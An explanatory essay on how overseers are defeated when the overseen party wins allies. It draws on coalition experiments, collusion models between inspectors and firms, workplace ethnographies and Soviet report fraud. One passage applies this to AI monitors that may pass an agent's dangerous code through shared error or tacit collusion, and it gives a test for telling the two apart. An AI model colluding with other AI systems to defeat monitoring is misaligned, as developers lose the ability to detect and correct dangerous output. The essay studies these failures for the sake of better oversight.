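# How oversight fails when the overseen party can recruit allies

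## What an overseer depends on and what an ally can change

In oversight, one party watches, judges and corrects another on behalf of a third. Company boards oversee executives for shareholders, safety inspectors oversee factories for the public, legislatures oversee government agencies for voters, and AI developers now use some AI models to oversee others. An overseer cannot see or do everything alone, so it relies on witnesses, colleagues, subordinates, superiors and often the general public. The overseen party can defeat it by winning some of these people over.

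### Three parties and a leaking valve

In an invented example, a solvent plant stands at the edge of a town. The residents want its tanks to be safe but cannot examine them, so their government employs a safety inspector with the power to close the plant. The residents are the principal, the party the oversight is for. The inspector is the overseer, and the plant's management is the overseen party. One night a corroded valve leaks solvent into a drain, and a shift worker sees it. Management would rather replace the valve next year than stop production now.

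For an inspector to close a plant over a leak, the inspector has to learn of the leak and judge it serious enough to act on. Somebody then has to carry out the closure order, and the order has to survive management's appeal. An ally is anyone whose silence, labour, protection or support helps management prevent the closure, and a different sort of ally can help at each step.

The shift worker can say nothing, perhaps out of loyalty to workmates, fear for the job, or a side deal to keep quiet in return for money or favours. If word does get out, the inspector may be the ally. An inspector who hopes for a post at the plant, or who has come to see its managers as sensible people under pressure, can record the leak as minor.

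Even if the inspector signs the closure order, it has no practical effect until contractors drain the tanks, a clerk suspends the licence and someone locks the gate. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, quote the economist Herbert Simon's definition of authority: a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to choose what the worker does. Simon added that the worker permits this only within an "area of acceptance". Staff who think the closure is wrong, or who will lose their wages because of it, may decide that it falls outside that area.

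Finally, management can influence the appeal by finding a patron above the inspector, such as a minister with the power to reopen the plant, or by winning over a public that protests until the minister finds it easier to reopen it. Political scientists know this pattern best from government agencies, which politicians oversee. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, reviews a long line of case studies and concludes that agencies with organised supporters can make it politically damaging for the politicians nominally in charge to punish or control them. One of the works it draws on, Schneider's study of senior officials in Mexico and Brazil, found that closeness to a political patron shielded officials from everyone except the patron, and that they had no strength of their own against the president. A plant that owes its reopening to one minister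 is similarly exposed to that minister, unlike a plant with half the town behind it.

Management can defeat oversight by breaking any one of the four steps. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work about 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since management can target the step where it has allies.

The steps also differ in how visible they are to the residents. A minister reopens a plant in public, and when contractors refuse to drain a tank, residents can see that it is still full. But there is no visible trace when a witness stays silent, or when an inspector never signs a closure order because he expects the minister to reverse it. Caughey and colleagues point out that students of bureaucracy cannot distinguish an agency that is never punished because it obeys perfectly from one that nobody can punish. Residents likewise cannot tell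 whether a year without plant closures means that the plants followed the rules or that nobody could close them.

### Formal and real authority

In the example, the inspector still has the legal power to close the plant, but the allies take away the inspector's power to determine the outcome. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority, and they built a model of how one party can hold the first while another holds the second. In their stock example, a large company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

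The model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate. (Aghion and Tirole call the superior the "principal"; in the plant the role belongs to the inspector.) The two face at least three possible projects that look alike at the start, and some of these would do serious harm. The subordinate studies the projects and learns what each is worth with probability *e*. The superior studies them too, and learns the same with probability *E*. Study costs both of them effort. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project worth most to the superior, an amount *B*. A superior who has learned nothing does not dare to pick blind and accepts whatever an informed subordinate recommends, which is the subordinate's own favourite. That favourite is worth on average only a fraction *α* of *B* to the superior, where *α* measures how far the two parties' interests agree. The superior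 can therefore expect

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of study.

Some invented numbers show what this implies. Let the superior learn the facts one time in five and the subordinate four times in five. The superior then really decides in 20 per cent of cases, the subordinate's proposal goes through in 64 per cent, and in the remaining 16 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens. With *α* at one half, the superior expects 0.52*B* before costs. Now load the superior with so much other work that *E* drops to one in twenty. The subordinate's share rises to 76 per cent and the superior's expectation falls to 0.43*B*, although the right to overrule is exactly what it was. (If *α* were 0.9 the same overload would cost the superior less than half as much.)

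Aghion and Tirole give overload and urgency as examples of how a superior loses control without giving up any rights. They illustrate urgency with company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished documents before getting involved, and then have little choice but to approve them. A witness who keeps quiet should have the same effect, because silence makes the facts harder to find.

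Superiors lose real authority when several of them share the right to intervene and all must agree. Under such a rule, the overseen party needs only one ally among them to block intervention. When interests diverge sharply, a subordinate may also say less to a superior who has formal authority than to one who does not, for fear of how the superior will use the information. Giving the inspector harsher powers could therefore make the plant's staff less willing to talk.

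How much a witness can change also depends on the kind of evidence. Hard information is evidence the receiver can check, so a source can hide it but not invent it. A dated photograph of the valve comes close. Soft information is a claim the receiver cannot check, such as a worker's impression that the foreman is careless. In the model, a soft report is only a suggestion, which the superior follows or ignores depending on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

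The model covers how information arrives and how the judgement is made. It covers little about refusal, because an informed superior in the model always gets the project they choose. Aghion and Tirole do note that subordinates would need to be able to quit if the superior's choice could hurt them badly. Quitting is one example of an outside option, which is whatever a party can fall back on if it leaves or defies the overseer.

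### Why the strongest of three can lose

Formal authority makes the inspector the strongest party in the example, but strength is a poor predictor of who wins once two parties can join against a third. The sociologist Theodore Caplow developed a theory of such three-party groups, or triads, in the 1950s. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, sets out its four assumptions. First, a stronger member of a triad can control a weaker one and will try to. Second, each member prefers controlling two others to controlling one, and controlling one to controlling none. Third, the strength of a pair is the sum of its members' strengths. Fourth, if a stronger member tries to force a weaker one into an alliance that does not benefit the weaker one, the weaker one will form a beneficial alliance against the stronger.

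If the inspector has a strength of 4, management 3 and the shift worker 2, the inspector is stronger than either of the others alone. But any two of them have a combined strength of at least 5, which beats the third. Management does better by siding with the worker, because it then controls both of the others. If it sides with the inspector, it controls only the worker and answers to the inspector. The inspector has no preference, because either alliance gives control of both other parties. The worker controls only the party left out, whichever that is, because the worker is the weaker partner in any pair.

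Caplow predicted that the weakest party, here the worker, would end up on the winning side. But he wrote that his assumptions did not determine whether the worker would prefer the stronger or the weaker of the two possible partners. The worker's choice decides whether the inspector or management wins.

The sociologist William Gamson later gave a reason to expect the first outcome. People tend to think that a partner's share of the winnings should be proportional to what the partner contributed. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) apply this to a $100 prize in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*. Each of the two weaker parties does best by allying with the other. The party with 3 can expect $60 from an alliance with the weakest party and about $43 from one with the strongest. The party with 2 can expect $40 from an alliance with the middle party and about $33 from one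 with the strongest.

W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's triads in 1957. *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes how thirty groups of three played a board game with a path of 67 spaces. Each player drew a weight, and at every throw of a die all three moved by the number on the die times their own weight. Without an alliance, the player with the highest weight was therefore certain to win. But any two players could ally at any moment, add their weights, and share the prize of 100 points as they agreed. Every group played three games with each of six sets of weights. For the set 4, 3 and 2, the last column below shows how many times each alliance formed, as reported by Cole (1970) in *Uelative Conflict*, beside the two theories.

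| Alliance | Others each partner controls (Caplow) | Split of $100 in proportion to strength | Times formed in 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with 3 | 2 and 1 | $57 and $43 | 9 |
| 4 with 2 | 2 and 1 | $67 and $33 | 20 |
| 3 with 2 | 2 and 1 | $60 and $40 | 59 |

The strongest player, who would have won every game if nobody had allied, belonged to 29 of the 88 alliances, while the weakest belonged to 79.

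The effect itself seems sound, though how far it applies to inspectors is an open question. Wissink and colleagues complained that the older studies had small samples and often used imaginary money, so they ran the 4-3-2 game again for real payment, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and found the same exclusion of the strongest player. Part of the cause was that strong players opened with larger demands, and weak players expected this and turned to each other from the start. Cole had earlier tested the role of shares more directly, using other weights with the same ordering. The two weaker players made 147 of 153 alliances when partners had to divide the prize in proportion to strength, and 75 of 145 when they had to split it equally. The second figure is still higher than the division of the prize alone can explain.

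Other results show what can weaken or reverse the pattern. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood had players repeat the 4-3-2 game twenty times, and by Preston's account the pattern faded as players came to see that a weight of 4 wins nothing alone when the other two can combine. A later experiment with 915 triads, reported in *Strength-is-weakness* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2023), is more relevant to oversight. Some players received their weights at random and others earned them, and the strongest player got into alliances more often when the strength was earned. An inspector's power comes from law rather than chance, so workers who accept it as rightful may be readier to side with the inspector than the students of 1957 were to side with the player who drew the 4.

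Timing can work against the overseer, though. *Too Big to Prevail* reports an experiment in which partners divided the prize only after forming an alliance. Greater voting power became a handicap under this arrangement, because weaker players feared what a strong partner would do when the prize was divided. An inspector who asks for testimony today but offers protection next year is asking witnesses for the same kind of trust.

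A common opponent can unite an overseer with the party it oversees. When Vinacke (1963), in *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, had triads compete against each other, the three members of each triad usually acted together, whatever their weights. Similarly, in a town afraid of losing its plant to a rival town, the inspector, managers and workers might all cooperate to keep it, leaving nobody to press the residents' interest in sound valves.

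These findings all come from people playing games for small sums, and the assumption that strengths add up is a poor fit for real oversight. One eyewitness can decide a case, while a thousand supporters of the plant may have no effect in court. The additive model is still useful for showing that the strongest party is vulnerable only when the other two are stronger combined. With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, for example, an alliance of the two weaker parties achieves nothing. An overseer can therefore protect itself by depending on fewer people as well as by gaining power.

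### Coalition, collusion and capture

Allies can defeat an overseer in ways that differ enough to need separate names. In oversight, a coalition is two or more parties acting together so that an overseer's decision is not made, not informed or not carried out. Collusion is a coalition that includes the overseer or one of its sources and whose members hide it from the principal. The economic literature mostly uses "collusion" more broadly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a standard definition of collusion as any coordinated departure from the rules by several actors for gain at others' expense. That definition includes firms that fix prices among themselves with no inspector involved.

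Capture is a lasting shift in which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It can happen without a bargain or secrecy. Idowu and colleagues describe a "cognitive" form, in which regulators who have dealt with an industry for years adopt its way of thinking without noticing. A captured inspector may thus report publicly, and honestly, that the valve is fine. Capture can also result from an overseer's own search for allies. Caughey and colleagues observe that agencies often come under the influence of other interests in gaining independence from politicians.

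These definitions can be hard to apply to real cases because the same organisation can bargain, join a coalition and collude in one month. Suppose the plant's workers have a union. When it bargains with management over pay, the two don't form a coalition in this sense, because no overseer's decision is at stake. If the union calls a strike to stop the closure, it and management are acting together against the inspector's order. That is a coalition, but not collusion, because everyone can see it. If union officials quietly tell everyone not to mention the drain, the inspector's sources have joined a concealed coalition, which is collusion.

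A lawful appeal to a court is normally part of oversight, even though management and its lawyers act together to block the inspector's order, as a coalition would, and a judge may help them. It counts as oversight because the residents, through their government, set up the court as well as the inspectorate, and they meant the order to stand only if it could survive review. A judge who weighs the evidence and reopens the plant has therefore completed the oversight. If the judge secretly owns shares in the plant, the court, which is an overseer at this stage, has joined a collusive coalition. Appeals that management files only to buy time are an intermediate case. They are lawful, but if the valve leaks throughout, the result for the residents is the same as if the inspector had been bribed.

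How a whistleblower's actions are labelled depends on which overseer one has in mind. Suppose the shift worker reports the leak to a foreman, the foreman orders silence, and the worker goes to the inspector. To the foreman, this is a coalition, because a subordinate and an outsider have joined to defeat a supervisor's decision. To the residents, the foreman is part of the overseen party, and the worker has repaired the first step of oversight. Nobody has concealed anything from the principal, so there is no collusion. Some legal systems deliberately provide this route. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, as Idowu and colleagues summarise it, obliges member states to provide safe reporting channels inside and outside the organisation and to protect those who use them from retaliation. Calling something a "coalition" does not imply that those resisting the overseer are right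 or wrong.

The last case involves AI agents and AI monitors. An AI agent is an AI model running with tools and a task, possibly as one of many simultaneous copies. An AI monitor is an AI model assigned to judge or flag another AI model's behaviour. Developers now often set one AI to watch another because agents produce work faster than people can read it.

Suppose two monitors check the same agent without any contact with each other, and both pass the same piece of dangerous code because they are alike. This is shared error, though the developer, who is the principal here, may mistake it for a conspiracy. Lack of contact alone does not rule out collusion, however. Idowu and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, which runs through messages or meetings, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match one another's moves without communicating. They cite simulations by Calvano and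 colleagues in which pricing programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating. Those programs could respond to each other's prices. Two monitors that never see each other's verdicts, or any effect of them, cannot respond to each other, so making one stricter would not change the other's verdicts. The developer can test for this by changing one monitor. If the other's verdicts stay the same, keeping the monitors further apart will not help, because both would still pass the same code.

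## Inspectors and co-workers who cover for the people they should report

An inspector who hides a leak usually has a reason, unlike monitors that merely share an error, because the inspector's job is to report leaks and hiding one is dangerous. The simplest reason is money. Economists have worked out how much a factory would offer an inspector for silence and how much the principal would have to pay to outbid it.

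The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model in 1986 and a simpler version in 1992. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) describes the 1992 version. The numbers below are invented but follow that version.

### A factory, an inspector and a bribe

A government wants a factory to treat a batch of waste, which is worth 500 to the government. Treatment costs the factory either 200 or 300, with equal probability, and only the factory knows which. If the government offers 300, the factory always accepts and the government gains 200. If it offers 200, the factory accepts only when its costs are low, so the government gains 300 half the time, or 150 on average. The government therefore offers 300, and a factory with low costs keeps the extra 100.

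To get some of this money back, the government hires an inspector. When costs are low, the inspector finds proof of it four times in five. When costs are high there is nothing to find. The proof is hard information, so the inspector can hide it but cannot invent it. Events run in this order:

1. The factory learns its cost, and both the factory and the inspector learn whether the inspector has proof.
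2. The government announces what it will pay each of them for each possible report.
3. The inspector offers the factory a side deal, naming a price for silence.
4. The inspector reports, the factory does the work, and everyone pays what they promised.

An inspector who always told the truth for a normal salary would save the government 100 in 40 per cent of cases, lowering the average bill from 300 to 260. But the proof costs the factory 100, so the factory will pay up to 100 to suppress it. Bribes tend to be worth less to the inspector than they cost the factory. The inspector has to hide the cash, and a job for the inspector's cousin may cost the factory more than the inspector thinks it is worth. In the model, *k* is the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches the inspector. If 40 per cent is lost, *k* is 0.6, and the inspector can gain at most 60 by keeping quiet.

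The side deal fails if the reward for proof, *s*, is at least that large:

*s* ≥ *k* × (what the report costs the factory) = 0.6 × 100 = 60.

With a reward of 60, the factory would have to pay 100 to compensate the inspector for losing it, and the inspector's silence is worth no more than that to the factory. The contract is then collusion-proof, meaning that no side deal leaves both of them better off than honest reporting. The government pays 284 on average. A naturally honest inspector would have saved it 40 on average, but 24 of that now goes on rewards.

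| Share of a bribe's value that survives (*k*) | Reward needed for proof | Government's average bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 268 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 284 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 296 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

When there are no transfer losses, as in the last row, the government pays what it would have paid with no inspector, because proof in the model only moves money from the factory to the government. Reporting a leaking valve can also benefit the residents who drink the water. If a reported leak costs the plant 100 in repairs and lost production, the reward is again 60, or 100 if there are no transfer losses, and residents might consider the report worth 100.

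By the same formula, a government that raises fines without raising its inspectors' pay makes bribery more attractive. If a report costs the plant 200 instead of 100, the necessary reward doubles to 120.

Tirole's 1986 version has no transfer losses, but both the inspector and the factory dislike risk. The inspector's dislike of risk makes side deals more expensive to prevent. Suppose the whole 100 can reach the inspector, so the inspector must earn 100 more for proof than for silence. The government could set the salary 40 below the going rate and add 100 for each proof. Since proof turns up 40 per cent of the time, the inspector earns the going rate on average, and the government keeps its full saving of 40. An inspector who is indifferent to risk accepts this, but one who dislikes risk wants extra pay because the income is uncertain. (With constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01, a standard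 textbook form, the extra is about 11.) An inspector who will never accept less than the going rate needs the full 100 on top of it, which averages 40 and uses up the saving. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) finds the same tension between insuring a supervisor and motivating one when evidence is soft.

The effect of collusion also depends on what the inspector checks. In *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000), the supervisor checks how much effort someone makes, and collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs as long as the evidence is hard. This is probably because effort is a choice. If the government promises a large reward for proof of neglect, a plant that expects an honest report will look after its valves, so there is no neglect to prove and no reward to pay. In Tirole's model the factory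 does not choose its costs, so the inspector keeps finding proof and the government pays each time. Kessler concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring what people do than by testing for hidden ability or technology.

### When the inspector can invent the evidence

Rewarding an inspector for proof is safe only if the inspector cannot fabricate it. The sociologist Melville Dalton, whose 1959 book on managers Baliga quotes, described chemists at an industrial plant who sampled the solution in a series of vats every day. The solution was about three times the ideal strength, ten degrees too hot, and flowing at double the expected rate. The chemists used "graphite analysis", meaning they penciled in false results, and reported that every point met the laboratory standard.

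With soft information, the reward of 60 becomes a reward for accusing the factory, whether or not the inspector has found anything. If the factory's costs are low, it accepts 200 and the inspector collects 60 for a guess. If its costs are high, it turns the job down and the waste stays where it is. An earlier version of Kessler's paper, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), states that collusion adds to the principal's costs only when a supervisor can falsify evidence.

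Baliga's solution is to ask the factory as well. The inspector and the factory announce at the same time whether there is proof of low costs. If both say there is, the factory gets 200 and the inspector gets 60. If both say there is none, the factory gets 300 and the inspector gets nothing. If they disagree, neither gets anything. When there is proof, agreeing to deny it would gain the factory 100 and lose the inspector 60. Replacing that 60 would take the factory's entire gain, so neither would be better off. When there is no proof, the inspector would gain 60 if both claimed there was, but a low-cost factory would lose 100, more than the inspector could repay from that gain. The government's average bill is 284, the same as with hard information.

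The government might cheat under this scheme by bribing one side to contradict the other, since disagreement saves it both payments. Baliga therefore makes the government forfeit a large sum whenever the announcements differ. False accusations are harder to prevent. A low-cost factory that expects one earns nothing by contradicting it and nothing by accepting 200 for work that costs 200, so it has no reason to object. Honest announcements and habitual false accusations are therefore both stable under Baliga's rules.

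Baliga's equivalence also depends on an inspector who sees either the truth or nothing. In *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, Cont finds that when signals are imperfect, the principal does better with evidence nobody can forge. The equivalence holds only in the limiting case of an accurate signal.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that side deals also suffer friction when the inspector does not know how much silence is worth to the factory. Their inspector has a clue about the factory's costs but not the exact figure, and must propose a side deal on that basis. An inspector who tries to get the most out of the factory ends up with a deal that sometimes produces misreports that do not serve the pair best. The principal can exploit this, so soft reports keep some value as long as the inspector remains partly uninformed. If the inspector knows the costs exactly, the two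 can strike a perfect deal and act as one party, which makes the reports worthless. An inspector who knows nothing about the costs has nothing useful to report. The most valuable inspector knows something in between, which suggests a drawback to leaving the same person at the same plant for twenty years, apart from any friendship that forms.

These two accounts differ on whether it helps to question the factory directly. Baliga's cross-check depends on it. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the principal does just as well by dealing only with the inspector and letting the inspector deal with the factory, because the two coordinate their answers anyway. They note that Celik, who gave the inspector a different kind of partial knowledge, found that direct contact could help. So the value of questioning the factory depends on what the parties know about each other, which a principal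 can rarely find out.

### Why a principal might let some of it happen

The inspectors discussed so far may lie, but they do not make honest mistakes. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, allow for such mistakes and find that a principal can then do better by allowing some bribery.

The paper's example is a drug company with a team of two researchers, who each choose whether to work or slack. If both work, the project succeeds. If one slacks, it succeeds with probability one half. A supervisor then assesses each researcher. With some probability the assessment is accurate, and otherwise each of the four possible verdicts on the pair is equally likely. Each researcher who works puts in effort valued at 10, and the company pays only when the project succeeds.

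The company has three options. It can ignore the supervisor and pay both researchers whenever the project succeeds. It can use a collusion-proof contract, which gives a badly assessed researcher's wage to the supervisor, who then has no reason to sell a better assessment. Or it can pay the supervisor nothing for bad assessments and let the researcher buy a correction, here for half the wage. Under this last contract, the company also pays both researchers if both get bad assessments. It sets each researcher's pay assuming the other is working, and under that assumption a verdict that both slacked must be wrong.

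With risk-neutral researchers, the formulas of Che and colleagues give these total wage bills for a successful project:

| How often the supervisor is right about both | Ignore the supervisor | Collusion-proof contract | Tolerate bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40.0 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| 51% | 40.0 | 39.0 | 36.6 |
| 85% | 40.0 | 23.5 | 29.1 |

With these numbers, tolerating bribes is cheapest when the supervisor is right between about 40 and 57 per cent of the time. If both researchers are working, every bad assessment is false, and a researcher who can bribe their way out of one loses half a wage instead of all of it. The bribe works like a fee for an appeal, but a researcher who is slacking can also pay it when the project succeeds by luck. The more accurate the supervisor, the more of the bad assessments are true, and the more the company loses by letting people bribe their way out of them.

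This argument for tolerating collusion applies only when there are several workers and the information is soft. With a single worker, Che and colleagues find that a collusion-proof contract is best. They also assume that the supervisor cannot alter an assessment without the researcher's help, which rules out extortion. Earlier work that they discuss, by Khalil and colleagues, did not make that assumption and reached a separate argument for tolerance. In that work, the supervisor could threaten to hide good news about a worker unless the worker paid. Extortion damaged incentives more than bribery did, and allowing some bribery reduced the room for extortion. Che and colleagues advise improving supervision where possible. An open appeal would probably correct many of the same mistakes, and it would not teach supervisors to take money.

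### A deal that no court will enforce

All of these models assume that the factory and the inspector keep their promises to each other. In reality, neither can sue if the other breaks the deal. The inspector can take the money and report the leak anyway, or the factory can refuse to pay after the inspector has kept quiet. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call enforceability a simplifying assumption that gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve. They write that actual side deals rest on trust, reciprocity or repeated dealings.

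Extending the factory example shows how repeated dealings can enforce a bribe in place of a court. Suppose the government offers only 50 for proof, less than the 60 the formula requires. The factory pays in advance at every inspection, and the inspector receives 60. An inspector who takes the money and reports anyway gains 50 today. But the factory never pays again, so the inspector then earns 50 per inspection for honest reports instead of 60 for silence, a loss of 10 each time. The deal holds only if, after each inspection, the chance of another with the same inspector is at least five in six. If the chance is lower, a reward of 50 is enough to break the deal.

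Two studies of real workplaces show that money and repetition only partly explain why people cover for each other. The sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in a Chicago machine shop in 1944 and kept notes. His article *Efficiency and "The Fix"* appeared in 1954 and is available in French in the collection *Un sociologue à l'usine*. The shop paid operators by the piece, so they lost money while waiting for a stockman to bring material or an inspector to approve their work. When management introduced new rules to tighten control, operators, stockmen and inspectors worked together to get around them.

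Little of this needed a bribe. The people involved dealt with each other shift after shift and traded help, such as prompt delivery of material or an inspection done without fuss. These favours lose little value in transfer. Being quick takes the stockman very little effort, and it may be worth a good deal to an operator on piece rates. In Tirole's model, *k* could even be above one, and a reward large enough to prevent collusion would then have to exceed everything the overseen party stood to lose.

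Roy also doubted that the rule-breakers were harming production. He argued that the workers were often the ones looking for an efficient way to do the job, and that management's rules got in their way. If he was right, the owners may have been better off because their rules failed. But the same workers also held output back. In his 1952 article, translated as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*, Roy found that the operators limited their work in several ways, including keeping to an agreed ceiling on production. People who know how to get round a rule together can use that knowledge to raise output or to restrict it.

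As one of the operators, Roy watched deals that an outside auditor would have missed, and he knew what the parties wanted from them. But he could not see what managers privately knew or chose to ignore, and he had no second shop where everyone obeyed the rules to compare with his own. Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* partly makes up for this. Burawoy spent ten months as a machine operator in the same factory thirty years later and compared his experience with Roy's. He argued that workers worked as hard as they did because the daily game of earning a bonus drew them into cooperating with the firm. On that reading, some of what Roy saw as the defeat of management was an arrangement that management could accept.

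### Accomplices in the Soviet plan

Soviet factory managers worked for a much harsher principal. Each factory and farm had an output target, and missing it by one percentage point could cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Some managers made up the difference by reporting goods that did not exist. The practice was common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) studies it using court and Communist Party records that were closed during the Soviet period.

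A manager could not usually do this alone. The factory waiting for the goods would notice at once that they had not come, and it had its own target to meet. So the manager needed that factory's silence, and often the silence of local officials too. The officials were supposed to check the figures, but their careers depended on reporting that every factory in the district had met its plan.

In August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals told Moscow that it had fulfilled its monthly plan. It did not finish the August tanks until 15 September, which left it far behind for September as well. The provincial party secretary found out and, instead of reporting the director, told him to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported fulfilling 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it did not complete until 15 October. The tank industry's minister then congratulated the factory on winning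 third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, and Harrison thinks this is probably how the scheme was exposed.

The party secretary needed no bribe, because exposing the factory would have damaged the province's record and his own. Tirole's formula assumes an inspector with no such interest, so it understates the reward that an overseer like the secretary would need. If a bribe can bring the inspector 60 and an honest report would do damage worth 30 to the inspector's reputation, the reward has to be 90. The Soviet government had created the risk of that damage by judging its overseers on the results of the people they oversaw.

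In one case from Ukraine, farm managers spent heavily to make it look as if they had met a quota. In November 1960 the republic's government was short of potatoes and let farms meet their quota with certificates for potatoes to be delivered in the spring. Officials in the Ovruch district met the local farm managers and issued certificates for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton, and the farms had to buy the potatoes back at 700 roubles a ton if they didn't deliver them. In spring there were no potatoes, and the farms paid. On paper the farms had met their quota, and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and workers in the industrial east of Ukraine went hungry. In Tirole's model, a factory never pays more for silence than silence is worth to it. The farm managers could spend more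 than that because they were using the farms' money to protect their own careers.

Harrison also describes what held such groups together. Soviet rules were so numerous and contradictory that almost everyone had broken some of them, and superiors collected the evidence. They often preferred to promote people with a compromised past, who were easier to control. Shared guilt partly replaces a court in enforcing a deal, because a member who betrays the others can expect them to reveal what they know in return. But such a deal is unstable, because once members suspect that the scheme is about to fail, each does better by confessing before the others do.

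Anyone outside the group who thought of reporting it had little to gain. Soviet leaders praised whistleblowers in principle, but retaliation was normal, according to studies by Nicholas Lampert that Harrison summarises. The studies found that people mostly complained about colleagues and immediate bosses, who were much closer to them than the authorities in Moscow. Some people reported abuses anyway. A few managers in the party files had met their targets with hidden stocks or unauthorised workers, which required no outside accomplice. All of them had also committed other abuses, and in every case the fraud was discovered because an insider reported those other abuses.

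Harrison's records include 59 summaries from the 160 trials held during a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, averaging three defendants each, and 88 cases that party investigators judged proven between 1943 and 1962, averaging five people each. These files name the accomplices and often give the sums, so they are much better evidence than the emigrants' recollections that earlier historians relied on. But they contain only frauds that somebody discovered. The trial summaries are a selection, and nobody knows how the party chose which complaints to pursue.

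Harrison tries to work out from these cases what the undiscovered ones looked like. Of the 59 trials, 37 had one or two defendants and only six had between three and five. He infers that groups of three to five were the best at staying hidden, because a smaller group could not include everyone who might notice the fraud and a larger one was too hard to hold together. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Frauds by one or two people may simply have been more common. In the party files, 34 cases involved three to five people, so groups of that size did get caught. The evidence for a gap at that size is a statistical test showing that the group sizes do not fit one particular smooth curve, which could happen for other reasons.

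His estimate of the total amount of fraud is even more indirect. He borrows a ratio from surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to making up data and 34 per cent to lesser misconduct, and concludes that minor Soviet frauds outnumbered the reported ones by a factor of a hundred or more. Former Soviet officials described small deceptions as routine, so minor frauds probably did outnumber the reported ones, but the size of his estimate depends on the scientists' ratio also holding for Soviet managers.

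The largest schemes grew too big to hide. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption, and the party chief of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, promised an enormous increase in deliveries. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as past ones, and bought meat from neighbouring provinces to sell to the state a second time. One province could do this for a while, but Khrushchev had praised Riazan in public, other provinces made the same promises, and they could not all meet their quotas by buying meat from each other. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

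## Staff who refuse to carry out the overseer's decision

At the solvent plant, even an honest inspector's closure order fails if the contractors refuse to drain the tanks. In November 2023, the staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defeated a decision by the company's board in a similar way. Many of those involved have since given interviews or testified under oath, so it is possible to look closely at why the board lost.

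### Why people obey

Herbert Simon's "area of acceptance" builds on the work of Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Barnard argued that authority rests on the consent of the people who receive orders, and he called the idea that it comes from the top a fiction. He held that people accept an order if they understand it, believe it serves the organisation's purpose, find it compatible with their own interests and can carry it out. The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority* traces the theory to an earlier writer, Mary Parker Follett.

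Barnard thought that everyone has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without consciously questioning the authority behind them. Incentives can widen this zone, according to Managers-Net. Barnard later came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people better than executive authority does. The article *Barnard's Regret* develops this idea by replacing indifference with "ethical acceptance". Staff who accept orders on ethical grounds presumably need to be told the reasons for unusual orders.

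Whether people accept an order also depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose one of ten contractors at the plant opposes the closure. If the other nine are going to drain the tank, this contractor would lose the job by refusing, and the tank would be drained anyway. If the other nine are going to refuse, this contractor would face abuse at the gate for turning up and couldn't drain the tank alone. The contractor has reason to obey in the first case and refuse in the second, with the same opinion of the closure in both. An order works when enough people expect enough others to obey it, so it can stop working when those expectations change, even if nobody changes their mind about its merits.

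### One changed threshold

Granovetter (1978) models this kind of dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot could start. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

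If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the window still breaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold has only risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does.

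The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the movement stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Small differences can matter in less tidy crowds too. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the rule gives about four people joining. If it is 13, all 100 join. An overseer who knew only how staff felt on average could not tell these two workforces apart.

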